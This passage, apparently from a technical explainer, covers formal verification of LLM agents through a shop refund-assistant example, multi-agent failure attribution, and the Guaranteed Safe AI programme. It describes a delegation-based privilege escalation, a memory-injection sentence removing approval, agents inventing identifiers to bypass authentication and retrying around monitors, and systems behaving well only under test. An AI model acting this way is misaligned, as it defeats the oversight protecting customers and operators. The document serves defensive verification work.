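Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be what the two assistants have paid the customer today. When components run side by side, each proof still holds for its own component, so the shop can combine the two results with "and":

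G(p₁ ≤ 100) ∧ G(p₂ ≤ 100)

This implies only that the sum never exceeds 200. But if neither assistant ever pays without approval, the pair never does either, because every payment comes from one of them. A requirement that applies to each action separately carries over from the parts to the whole. A limit on a total is not such a requirement, and neither is a requirement that some agent eventually answer or that two agents never act at the same time.

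*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is the standard method for these cases. The verifier proves that a component meets its requirement as long as its surroundings behave in a certain way, and then proves that the other components do make the surroundings behave in that way. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨R⟩ for "in every run where the assumption A holds, a system containing the component M satisfies R", and M₁ ∥ M₂ for two components running side by side. The simplest rule is:

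from ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨R⟩, conclude ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨R⟩

If the first component guarantees A in any environment, and the second guarantees R whenever A holds, then the two together guarantee R.

With the original assistants, the best available A is *p*₁ ≤ 100. The second proof then fails, because the second assistant may pay $100 on top of the first one's $100. This failure shows the engineer what to change. Suppose the first assistant gets a limit of $60 and the second a limit of $40:

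1. ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨G(p₁ ≤ 60)⟩ holds because of the first assistant's own limit.
2. ⟨G(p₁ ≤ 60)⟩ M₂ ⟨G(p₁ + p₂ ≤ 100)⟩ holds because the second assistant adds at most $40.
3. By the rule, the two together never pay the customer more than $100 a day.

The method also limits state explosion, because the second check needs only the second component and a simple description of what the first guarantees. Dantas and colleagues list such contracts between LLM agents as a research direction.

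Splitting the limit is safe, but if the shop owes a customer $80, neither assistant can pay all of it. A shared ledger solves this. Before paying *x* dollars, an assistant must reserve them in the ledger, which grants the reservation only if today's reservations for that customer, including *x*, total at most $100. The limit then follows from two guarantees, that the ledger never grants more than $100 per customer per day and that each assistant pays no more than its grants. The same proof works for any number of assistants.

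The ledger has to check the total and update it in a single step. Otherwise this can happen:

1. The first assistant reads the total, which is 0.
2. The second assistant reads the total, which is still 0.
3. Each reserves $100 and pays it.

A model checker easily finds this run if the system model treats reading and writing as separate steps, but misses it if the engineer has merged them. A crash can also break the limit if the assistant restarts and pays twice on the same grant. If the assistant reserves money and crashes before paying, the customer is left waiting but the limit isn't broken. The nightly script must also use the ledger.

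### When agents pass work to one another

The ledger works because the assistants interact in a single, simple way. Agents that give each other tasks in plain language interact in many more ways. Allegrini and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong and connect them to the mixing of communication standards. The standard for calling tools treats a tool as trusted, while the standard for delegating to other agents must allow for agents that may be unreliable or hostile.

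In *circular delegation*, agent A passes a task to agent B, which passes it back to A, and so on without end. Suppose the refund assistant sends doubtful claims to a fraud agent, which sends claims with missing details back to the refund assistant. For each agent, an engineer might prove

G(received → F(answered ∨ passed on))

Both formulas are true, and the customer never hears anything.

Assume-guarantee reasoning can hide this problem if the assumptions are circular. Suppose the refund assistant answers every claim if the fraud agent does, and vice versa. Both statements are true of the endless exchange, because neither agent ever answers. Circular assumptions can be harmless for safety properties. If each agent obeys a rule for as long as the other has obeyed it so far, neither can be the first to break it. A liveness property has no such first violation, so the verifier needs a quantity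 that falls with each hand-off and can't fall forever. For example, each claim could carry the number of hand-offs it has left. Each delegation lowers the number by one, and at zero the agent holding the claim must answer it or call a person.

In Allegrini and colleagues' model, the host agent's graph of sub-tasks has no cycles, so two of its sub-tasks can't wait for each other. But the graph contains only the sub-tasks that the host agent created. If an outside agent receives one of them and passes it on, the graph doesn't record this, so the handoff can create a cycle that goes unnoticed.

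Another failure is *privilege escalation*, in which an agent without access to a sensitive tool gives an innocent-sounding task to an agent that has the credentials, and the second agent uses the tool on the first one's behalf. In the shop, a chat agent that answers general questions might have no access to payments. A customer persuades it to ask the refund assistant to "correct the balance on order 17", and the refund assistant pays. Both agents obeyed their access rules, because the chat agent never called the payment tool and the refund assistant was allowed to call it.

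To prevent this, the payment tool has to check everyone who passed the request along:

G(pay(r) → every agent in chain(r) may request payments)

Here chain(*r*) is the list of agents that handled request *r*. The rule applies to the whole system, and it works only if the agents can't alter the list. The approval rule is more robust because it applies to the payment itself. If the payment tool requires a manager's approval for every refund, the chat agent's trick fails no matter how many agents the request passed through.

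Allegrini and colleagues also mention simpler failures. A specialist agent may receive a task correctly but fail to put its details into the form a tool needs. A reporting agent may query a database before another agent has confirmed that the data are available, and so report unverified data. In both cases, one component relies on something that no other component guarantees. Writing down what each component relies on would reveal this, even without a proof.

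### What AgentVerify composes

Verifying several LLM agents together is harder than verifying one. According to Dantas and colleagues, the time to check a single agent grows moderately with the size of its system model. For several agents running at once, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the components, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. It is harder still to find out what a group of agents could bring about by working together, for example whether two assistants could withdraw money that neither could withdraw alone. If the agents remember everything that has happened to them but can't observe each other's internal state, no procedure answers such questions in general. LLM agents usually can't see one another's reasoning, but their memory is limited, so the question is decidable, though answering it still takes a lot of computation.

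Dantas and colleagues found two studies that verify systems of several agents, and both turn the system into one single-threaded machine before checking it. One of them is AgentVerify, a system from April 2026 described as "compositional" verification. As in the refund assistant's system model, the language model may return anything, and a finite-state machine represents the surrounding program. AgentVerify has 23 templates for temporal logic formulas, covering memory, tool calls, calls to outside skills, and contact with people. An engineer can check these four groups of rules for a single agent separately and then combine them. In their comparison of what such systems cover, Dantas and colleagues mark interaction between agents as something AgentVerify doesn't address.

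Its developers tested it on 15 made-up scenarios, using one agent with 15 tools and GPT-4 Turbo as its language model. The main version examines the record of a run after the run has ended:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AgentVerify, examining finished runs | 86.7% |
| Separate conditions before and after each action | 80.0% |
| AgentVerify, assume-guarantee version | 26.7% |
| AgentVerify, monitoring during the run | 6.7% |

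The top two results differ by the equivalent of one scenario in 15, and the developers report that the difference isn't statistically significant. The assume-guarantee version splits the agent into four parts, such as its memory and the component that sends tool calls, and checks each on assumptions about the others. It missed 73% of the violations. The cause is probably the assumptions or the division into parts, which the developers specified by hand, because the assume-guarantee rule itself never misses a violation in a system model if someone has proved all its premises.

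Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and rated 12 of them, including AgentVerify, as having a high risk of bias. These are preprints and early-stage papers with problems such as limited testing in a single domain or claims of effectiveness without figures. Dantas and colleagues also classify AgentVerify as checking plans before execution, but its published tests used recorded runs. Even a perfect score on those tests would not have been a proof about the agent.

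### Tracing a failure to one agent

If a system of several agents fails, its developers want to know which agent to repair. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) measures how well language models can work this out. It uses 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with records of everything each component received and produced. Experts labeled the responsible component and the decisive step in each run. When given the correct answer to the task, the best method that only read the records named the right component in 65.9% of the runs and the right step in 30.3%. Its scores fell to 54% and 17% when it saw only the components' outputs, and rose to 66.7% and 33.3% when it could read the full records and rerun the system from a suspect step. Without the correct answer, the method that only read the full records scored 59.1% and 26.1%.

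Newer language models are better at finding the agent responsible for a failure, but finding the faulty step is still difficult. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on an older benchmark that records only outputs. On the benchmark's longer transcripts, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in 82.1% of cases and the right step in 35.7%. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, found the right step in 39.3%, but the percentages suggest only 28 test cases, which would make this a difference of one transcript. Part of the difficulty may be that a model's answers leave out information present in its internal activity. In the study's tests on small open models, a simple classifier trained on that activity usually located the faulty step much more often than the model's own answers did.

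A structured method can partly make up for a weaker model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used the much older GPT-4o to trace how an error spreads from step to step. On a larger set of the long transcripts, this method found the right agent in 74.1% of cases and the right step in 32.8%, compared with 12% and 4.2% for random guessing.

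These scores depend on there being one right answer. Liao and colleagues call a step decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Several steps in a run can meet this condition, so by convention they count the earliest. If another component had the job of catching the mistake, Chen and colleagues instead blame that component, because the run could still have succeeded until that component missed it.

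Suppose a manager has approved a refund for order 17 without seeing the amount, and the following happens:

1. The refund assistant writes $400 instead of $40.
2. A checking agent, whose job is to compare the amount with the invoice, lets it through.
3. The payment tool sends $400.

Correcting either of the first two steps would have prevented the overpayment. The refund assistant is at fault under Liao and colleagues' convention, but the checking agent is at fault under Chen and colleagues'. Experts sometimes disagree even when they follow the same convention. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

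A model checker's counterexample alone also doesn't show which part of a system is at fault. In the refund assistant, the fault could lie with the note or the restart. The engineer removed the violation by having the program write its note later, but having it ask the manager again after every restart would also have worked.

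## Whether a proof about an agent model holds for the deployed system

The model checker found no violation in the repaired refund assistant, but it searched only a system model with four reachable states. The deployed system includes a program on a server, a language model that another company hosts, a payment tool, and a manager who reads requests between meetings. To get from the proof to "this shop never pays a refund that nobody approved", one needs four further claims:

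- The code does nothing that the system model leaves out.
- The system running today is the one the engineer examined.
- The terms in the formula match the facts, so *approved* is true only if a manager approved.
- The specification expresses what the shop wanted.

Any of these can be false even though the proof is valid.

### From the system model to the code

In the system model, *approved* stays true once it becomes true. Suppose the real program lets a manager withdraw an approval within five minutes, but checks for approval only when it queues a payment, not when it sends the money. If a manager approves a refund and withdraws the approval after the program queues the payment, the program still sends the money. The shop has then paid a refund without approval, even though the proof contains no mistake.

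An exact condition rules this out. Let *a*(*s*) be the model state that corresponds to the program state *s*, which one finds by reading the three facts off the program's memory. The program must start in a state that corresponds to the model's start state, and for every step from *s* to *s*′ that the program can take,

a(s) = a(s′), or the model has a step from a(s) to a(s′)

Every state the program reaches then corresponds to one the model checker visited, so a rule that something *always* holds carries over from the model to the program. The "undo" button breaks the condition, because it makes *approved* false again and the model has no such step. The condition is not enough for rules that something *eventually* happens, because it permits steps that change none of the three facts, and a program caught in a loop can take such steps forever.

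Checking this condition for a large program is a verification project in itself. One can avoid that check by proving properties of the code directly, as the seL4 researchers did for their kernel and Claude did for open-source libraries. The shop could also put a small checking program in front of the payment tool, as with Agent-C, so that only this program has to match its model.

### When the running system changes

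Suppose that after the engineer has finished, the provider replaces the language model, a colleague rewrites the assistant's instructions to sound friendlier, and the shop adds a tool for bank transfers. The approval rule survives some of these changes. A proof that the assistant pursues the goal of settling refunds, if anybody had one, would survive none:

| Change | Proof of the approval rule | Proof that the assistant pursues its goal |
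|---|---|---|
| New language model | Still holds | Has to be redone |
| New instructions | Still holds | Has to be redone |
| New payment tool | Has to be redone | Has to be redone |
| New version of the surrounding program | Has to be redone | Has to be redone |

The approval rule still holds after the first two changes because the system model already lets the language model choose any available action. But the system model has no step for a bank transfer, so the new tool could send money without approval. Whether the agent pursues a goal depends on what the language model chooses, and therefore on its weights and instructions. For LLM agents, a defining property like goal pursuit is much easier to break than a required property that ordinary code enforces.

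The assistant's behaviour can also change when nobody has updated anything. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) points out that an agent uses the same machinery to interpret an email as it does to interpret its instructions, so nothing in its structure separates an observation from a command. If a customer writes "refunds for this account need no approval" and the assistant saves that sentence to memory, the assistant may act on it weeks later. The surrounding program will still block the payment, but a proof about the language model's behaviour would have to cover every sentence that might end up in memory.

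### Verifying a policy generator

Foster thinks this difficulty is built into LLM agents. A *policy* maps what a system has observed to what it does. A Kubernetes operator, for example, is a program that keeps a group of servers in a desired state by applying known corrections whenever they drift from it. Its developer wrote the policy in advance, so others can inspect and test it before anyone uses the program. An LLM agent receives a goal in ordinary language and works out a new course of action. According to Foster, the thing to verify is then a policy *generator* rather than a policy.

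Planning programs also decide what to do while they run, and one called Remote Agent did so on a spacecraft about 25 years ago. Foster answers that engineers gave these planners a formal description of the possible states and each action's effects. An LLM agent has to learn while running what a tool does and whether an action can be undone. This matters for verification because the planner's formal description is most of what a verifier would need for a system model.

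Foster starts from a property list, according to which agents are persistent, autonomous and goal-directed and operate in open environments. But he thinks the list doesn't fully capture what is new, and he defines an agent by four components, (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*):

- *G* is a specification of the goal, which may be incomplete and may change.
- Π is the policy generator, which determines courses of action from goals, observations, memory and available capabilities.
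- *M* is memory that persists across interactions and influences later behaviour.
- *E* is the interface to the environment, meaning the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive.

The refund assistant fits this definition, and its language model implements most of Π. The nightly script doesn't fit because its policy is fixed, and neither does a language model without memory.

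Foster calls the definition "a conceptual decomposition, not a formal computational model". He deliberately leaves open what exactly Π takes in and returns, how to represent observations and histories, and when a goal counts as satisfied. A verifier would have to settle all of these before proving anything from the definition, and Foster names a rigorous version as a research goal. He also leaves out authority, which he regards as a relationship between an agent and the person it acts for. Even a fully formal version of the four components would therefore omit the subject of the shop's most important rule, the approval rule. The assistant is always *able* to pay, so that rule is entirely about whether it has the authority to do so.

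The distinction between a policy and a generator is not entirely sharp. Foster acknowledges that a trained language model is itself a fixed function. If the goal and the whole conversation count as observations, the refund assistant has a single enormous policy that existed before the first customer wrote. But nobody can inspect a policy that large, so his practical conclusion still holds.

In his section on correctness, Foster states what a proof about a generator would have to establish. Let *S*_safe be the set of acceptable states. The agent stays within this *safety envelope* if

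for every policy π that Π may generate, every state reachable under π is in S_safe

He says that proving this directly may be impractical, or possible only in a trivial way, as with an assistant that can't pay anybody. He proposes enforcing important rules outside the generator, in a small trusted mechanism such as a sandbox, a spending limit or a program that checks each action. The proof then has to cover only that mechanism. The approval rule in the refund assistant already works this way.

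Foster suggests other criteria for how well an agent performs within its envelope. One is *regret*, the difference between what the best possible policy would have achieved with full information and what the agent achieved. If 100 customers are owed refunds and the assistant settles 93, its regret is 7. But guaranteeing a limit on regret requires some knowledge of which customers will write and what they will claim. Foster accepts that nobody yet knows how to guarantee such a limit in open environments.

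### From formal terms to facts

Suppose the shop abandons the approval button and lets managers reply by email. One writes, "I approved her last claim, but hold this one until I see the receipt." The language model misreads this and sets *approved* to true, and the assistant pays. The run satisfies the specification in every state. What the shop wants to conclude needs an extra premise:

1. G(paid → approved), which the model checker established.
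2. G(approved → a manager has approved), which is the extra premise.
3. Therefore, G(paid → a manager has approved).

The second line is about emails and people, so no search of the system model can establish it. The line was much more likely to be true with the button, though someone else could press the button on an unlocked computer. Researchers who verify BDI agents leave the same gap when they prove what an agent does given its beliefs but not whether those beliefs are accurate.

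LLM agents also widen this gap by making up information. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. A rule that the agent must supply an identifier before it opens an account doesn't help if the agent can make one up. Dantas and colleagues compared seven verification and enforcement systems and found that six don't address whether such credentials are genuine and that the seventh, Agent-C, does so only partially. They suggest looking up each identifier in a trusted record. This is ordinary programming, but none of the systems they reviewed does it.

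### From the specification to what people wanted

Even if *approved* always matches the facts, the rule may not achieve its purpose. Suppose the manager receives 300 requests a day and approves them all at five o'clock without opening any. Every payment has a genuine approval, but the shop wanted somebody to look at the claims. The formula fell short even though the shop chose it itself, without the distortion that language models often introduce when they translate requirements into formal languages. Foster advises treating human attention as scarce and deciding in advance which cases deserve it. The shop might let small refunds through automatically so the manager has time to read the large ones.

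The shop also wants its customers to get their refunds. Researchers measure both aims together with the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating the specification. Kamath and colleagues reported this rate for Agent-C under the name "utility".

According to Dantas and colleagues, the most consequential finding in their survey is that a monitor can block nearly all unsafe actions while the agent still completes very few tasks both safely and correctly. The study behind this finding tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, the benchmark of customer-service tasks also used to test Agent-C. The monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one action, the agents tried others, often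 with invented identifiers, and many got stuck in a loop of failed attempts.

The percentages for actions and tasks differ partly because a task can include many unsafe attempts. If an agent makes 20 unsafe attempts during a task, and the monitor independently catches each with a probability of 94%, it catches all of them only 0.94²⁰ ≈ 29% of the time. But the two percentages don't show how many tasks failed because of the blocking, since small models fail many of these tasks anyway. The rate can also be higher. With Agent-C, which has the model try again after a block, it was at least 36% on the same benchmark, though with stronger models.

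Another approach is to predict violations. ProbGuard uses recorded runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from each situation to the next, and warns when a violation becomes likely. In a study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. In simulated driving, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. However, about a third of the unsafe behaviour in the household study remained, and the estimates may no longer apply if someone changes the agent.

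Dantas and colleagues grade the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medical research that rates evidence from High to Very Low. Each claim starts at High and loses a level for each of four weaknesses it has: poor study methods, conflicting results, narrow or artificial test conditions, and too little data. Two claims are rated Moderate and seven Very Low, a rating that means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The result about blocking 94% of unsafe actions drops three levels to Very Low because it comes from a single study of one kind of task and has no confidence intervals. The claim about ProbGuard's early warnings is also Very Low.

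The two claims rated Moderate are modest. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a 2,000-case safety benchmark, and the other is that language models usually write well-formed temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues add that GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, so a stricter reader should lower every rating by a level. They repeated their literature search to check the selection of studies and found ten relevant papers that the first search had missed. The low ratings apply to measured results, including the 100% conformance of agents with Agent-C, not to theorems. More experiments could produce a different figure in other settings, but they couldn't refute a correct proof about Agent-C's rules.

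### Putting the world into the proof

The most ambitious answer to these problems is to include the relevant parts of the world in the proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the research programme that davidad's earlier plan anticipated. They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for very capable systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers also assume that the system will later meet inputs similar to those they tested. A system might also behave well only when it detects a test, which would weaken the evidence for any property that testers infer from its behaviour.

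A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee that has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. The world model allows a proof to cover outcomes, such as whether the right customer gets the money, rather than only which inputs lead to which outputs, such as a payment command after an approval.

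Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component on a scale:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want in every context |
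| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound or proof short enough for people to check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which at least measures how much of the possible behaviour it has covered. The approval rule for the refund assistant is a level 3 specification, and a model checker that searches every state provides a level 9 guarantee. The world model is much less complete. It specifies that a manager may approve, but not how an email could be misread.

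The engineer could extend the model without a theory of how managers behave. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the world model a set of things each person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. A manager might approve, refuse, write something ambiguous or never reply. If the language model may misread any of the manager's emails, the model checker will find a run in which the assistant pays without approval. The engineer can fix the design by bringing back the approval button, or estimate how often the language model misreads emails and prove a bound on the probability of an unapproved payment.

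World models can of course be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take this into account. Suppose a system provably meets its specification in the world model for *n* steps, and at each step the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε, given that it has been right so far. The system then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

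(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is correct, but it requires very accurate models. If the shop's world model is wrong about one refund in 10,000, the bound for a month with 10,000 refunds is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To guarantee 99%, the model can be wrong about only one refund in a million. The real probability may be higher, because not every error in a world model leads to a violation, but the proof doesn't establish that.

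### Objections, replies and the programme in 2026

A critic of these ideas argued in 2024 that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, programming faults account for about a fifth of a Mars mission's risk of failure, and verifying the software does not reduce the other risks.

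The critic also thinks that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful, one would have to predict what a new virus does to a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about a particular body, and researchers who mapped one cubic millimetre of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Another critic estimates in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proposal of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

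Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The first reply is sound, but it shows only that proofs and tests both depend on assumptions, not that either is reliable. The second is weaker than it looks, because a verifier needs a model that covers every plan, and an attacker can succeed with one that is good enough for a single plan.

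A better reply is that a specification can be stricter than necessary. Proving that a synthesis machine makes only sequences from an approved list doesn't require simulating the human body. Biologists would still have to compile the list, and the laboratory couldn't make harmless sequences that aren't on it. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose machines that provably can't make specific pathogens. This is far more feasible than excluding everything harmful, though the proof might not cover a slightly altered pathogen.

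The critic also objects that, even if everyone accepts a proof about a synthesis machine, somebody has to establish that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with no altered circuits or hidden changes. Proponents suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. This may work for a sealed device, but a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer that runs it.

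One defender of the programme replied to the critic that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify instead of having to verify whatever already exists. Another participant in the discussion agreed for software that must resist attacks, but not for software that must never harm anything else. Proving that a program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require a description of every server it might contact. The defender then described the narrower aim of securing software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI systems. That aim avoids the hardest modelling problems, but it doesn't address what an AI system might do outside the protected infrastructure.

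The critic and the defender also disagreed about how much AI would help. The defender cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a doctoral level by 2026, and AI systems have since passed that level. The critic had accepted that AI would help with proofs but thought the real obstacles were modelling and specification, which have not become easy in the same way.

The largest public effort of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally planned to fund a team to develop the machine-learning capabilities it needed, but stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, davidad, who then led the programme, said frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected many of these capabilities to arrive without the programme's help. He also thought it more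 likely than not that no team would be selected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now expanding its other main technical area, turning its software tools into open infrastructure, and moving towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Nora Ammann is now programme director and has written a new version of its thesis. Cybersecurity and microelectronics are sensible choices because code and chip designs already have exact descriptions, unlike viruses and human bodies.

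### Monitoring, repeating and quantifying

The simplest way for engineers to make a proof more useful without modelling the whole world is to monitor its assumptions. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car has a detailed specification for the conditions its designers modelled, such as certain kinds of road and weather. The car monitors these conditions, and if they are about to stop holding, it switches to a backup system that has fewer safety rules and depends on weaker assumptions.

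The shop's proof assumes that all refunds go through one payment tool, so a separate program could similarly compare the bank's list of payments with the managers' approvals every hour and stop all refunds if the two don't match. This would have exposed both the "undo" fault and the bank-transfer tool, though only after some money had gone out. The shop would find it harder to monitor whether managers read what they approve, but it could occasionally insert an obviously false claim and see whether anyone approves it.

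The shop also needs to repeat the verification after any change that affects the proof. To make sure nobody forgets, the payment tool can store a digital fingerprint of the verified program and of the list of tools, and block payments if either has changed. The approval rule doesn't require fingerprints of the language model or its instructions. If the enforcement mechanism is kept small, as Foster recommends, most updates don't change it, and AI has greatly reduced the work of producing new proofs when they are needed.

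The shop can state probabilities for the assumptions that remain uncertain. Suppose that, for any one refund, the chance is at most 0.01% that the program does something outside the system model, at most 0.01% that someone has changed the system without a new proof, and at most 0.1% that *approved* is wrongly true. The chance of an unapproved payment is then at most the sum, 0.12%, even if the failures are related. In a month with 10,000 refunds, the expected number of such payments is at most 12.

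The shop can measure the last of these probabilities. If it asks managers about 3,000 randomly chosen approvals and all are genuine, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% are false. The other two figures are mostly judgement. The engineer can also use the sum of the probabilities to decide where to work next. A better proof could lower it by at most 0.01 percentage points, while a more reliable approval signal could lower it by ten times as much.

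A second check can reduce the risk further if it fails independently of the first. If two readers each misread one email in 100, and their errors are independent, both will misread the same email about once in 10,000. But two copies of the same language model will tend to misread the same emails, so the shop would gain more from asking managers to press a button again.
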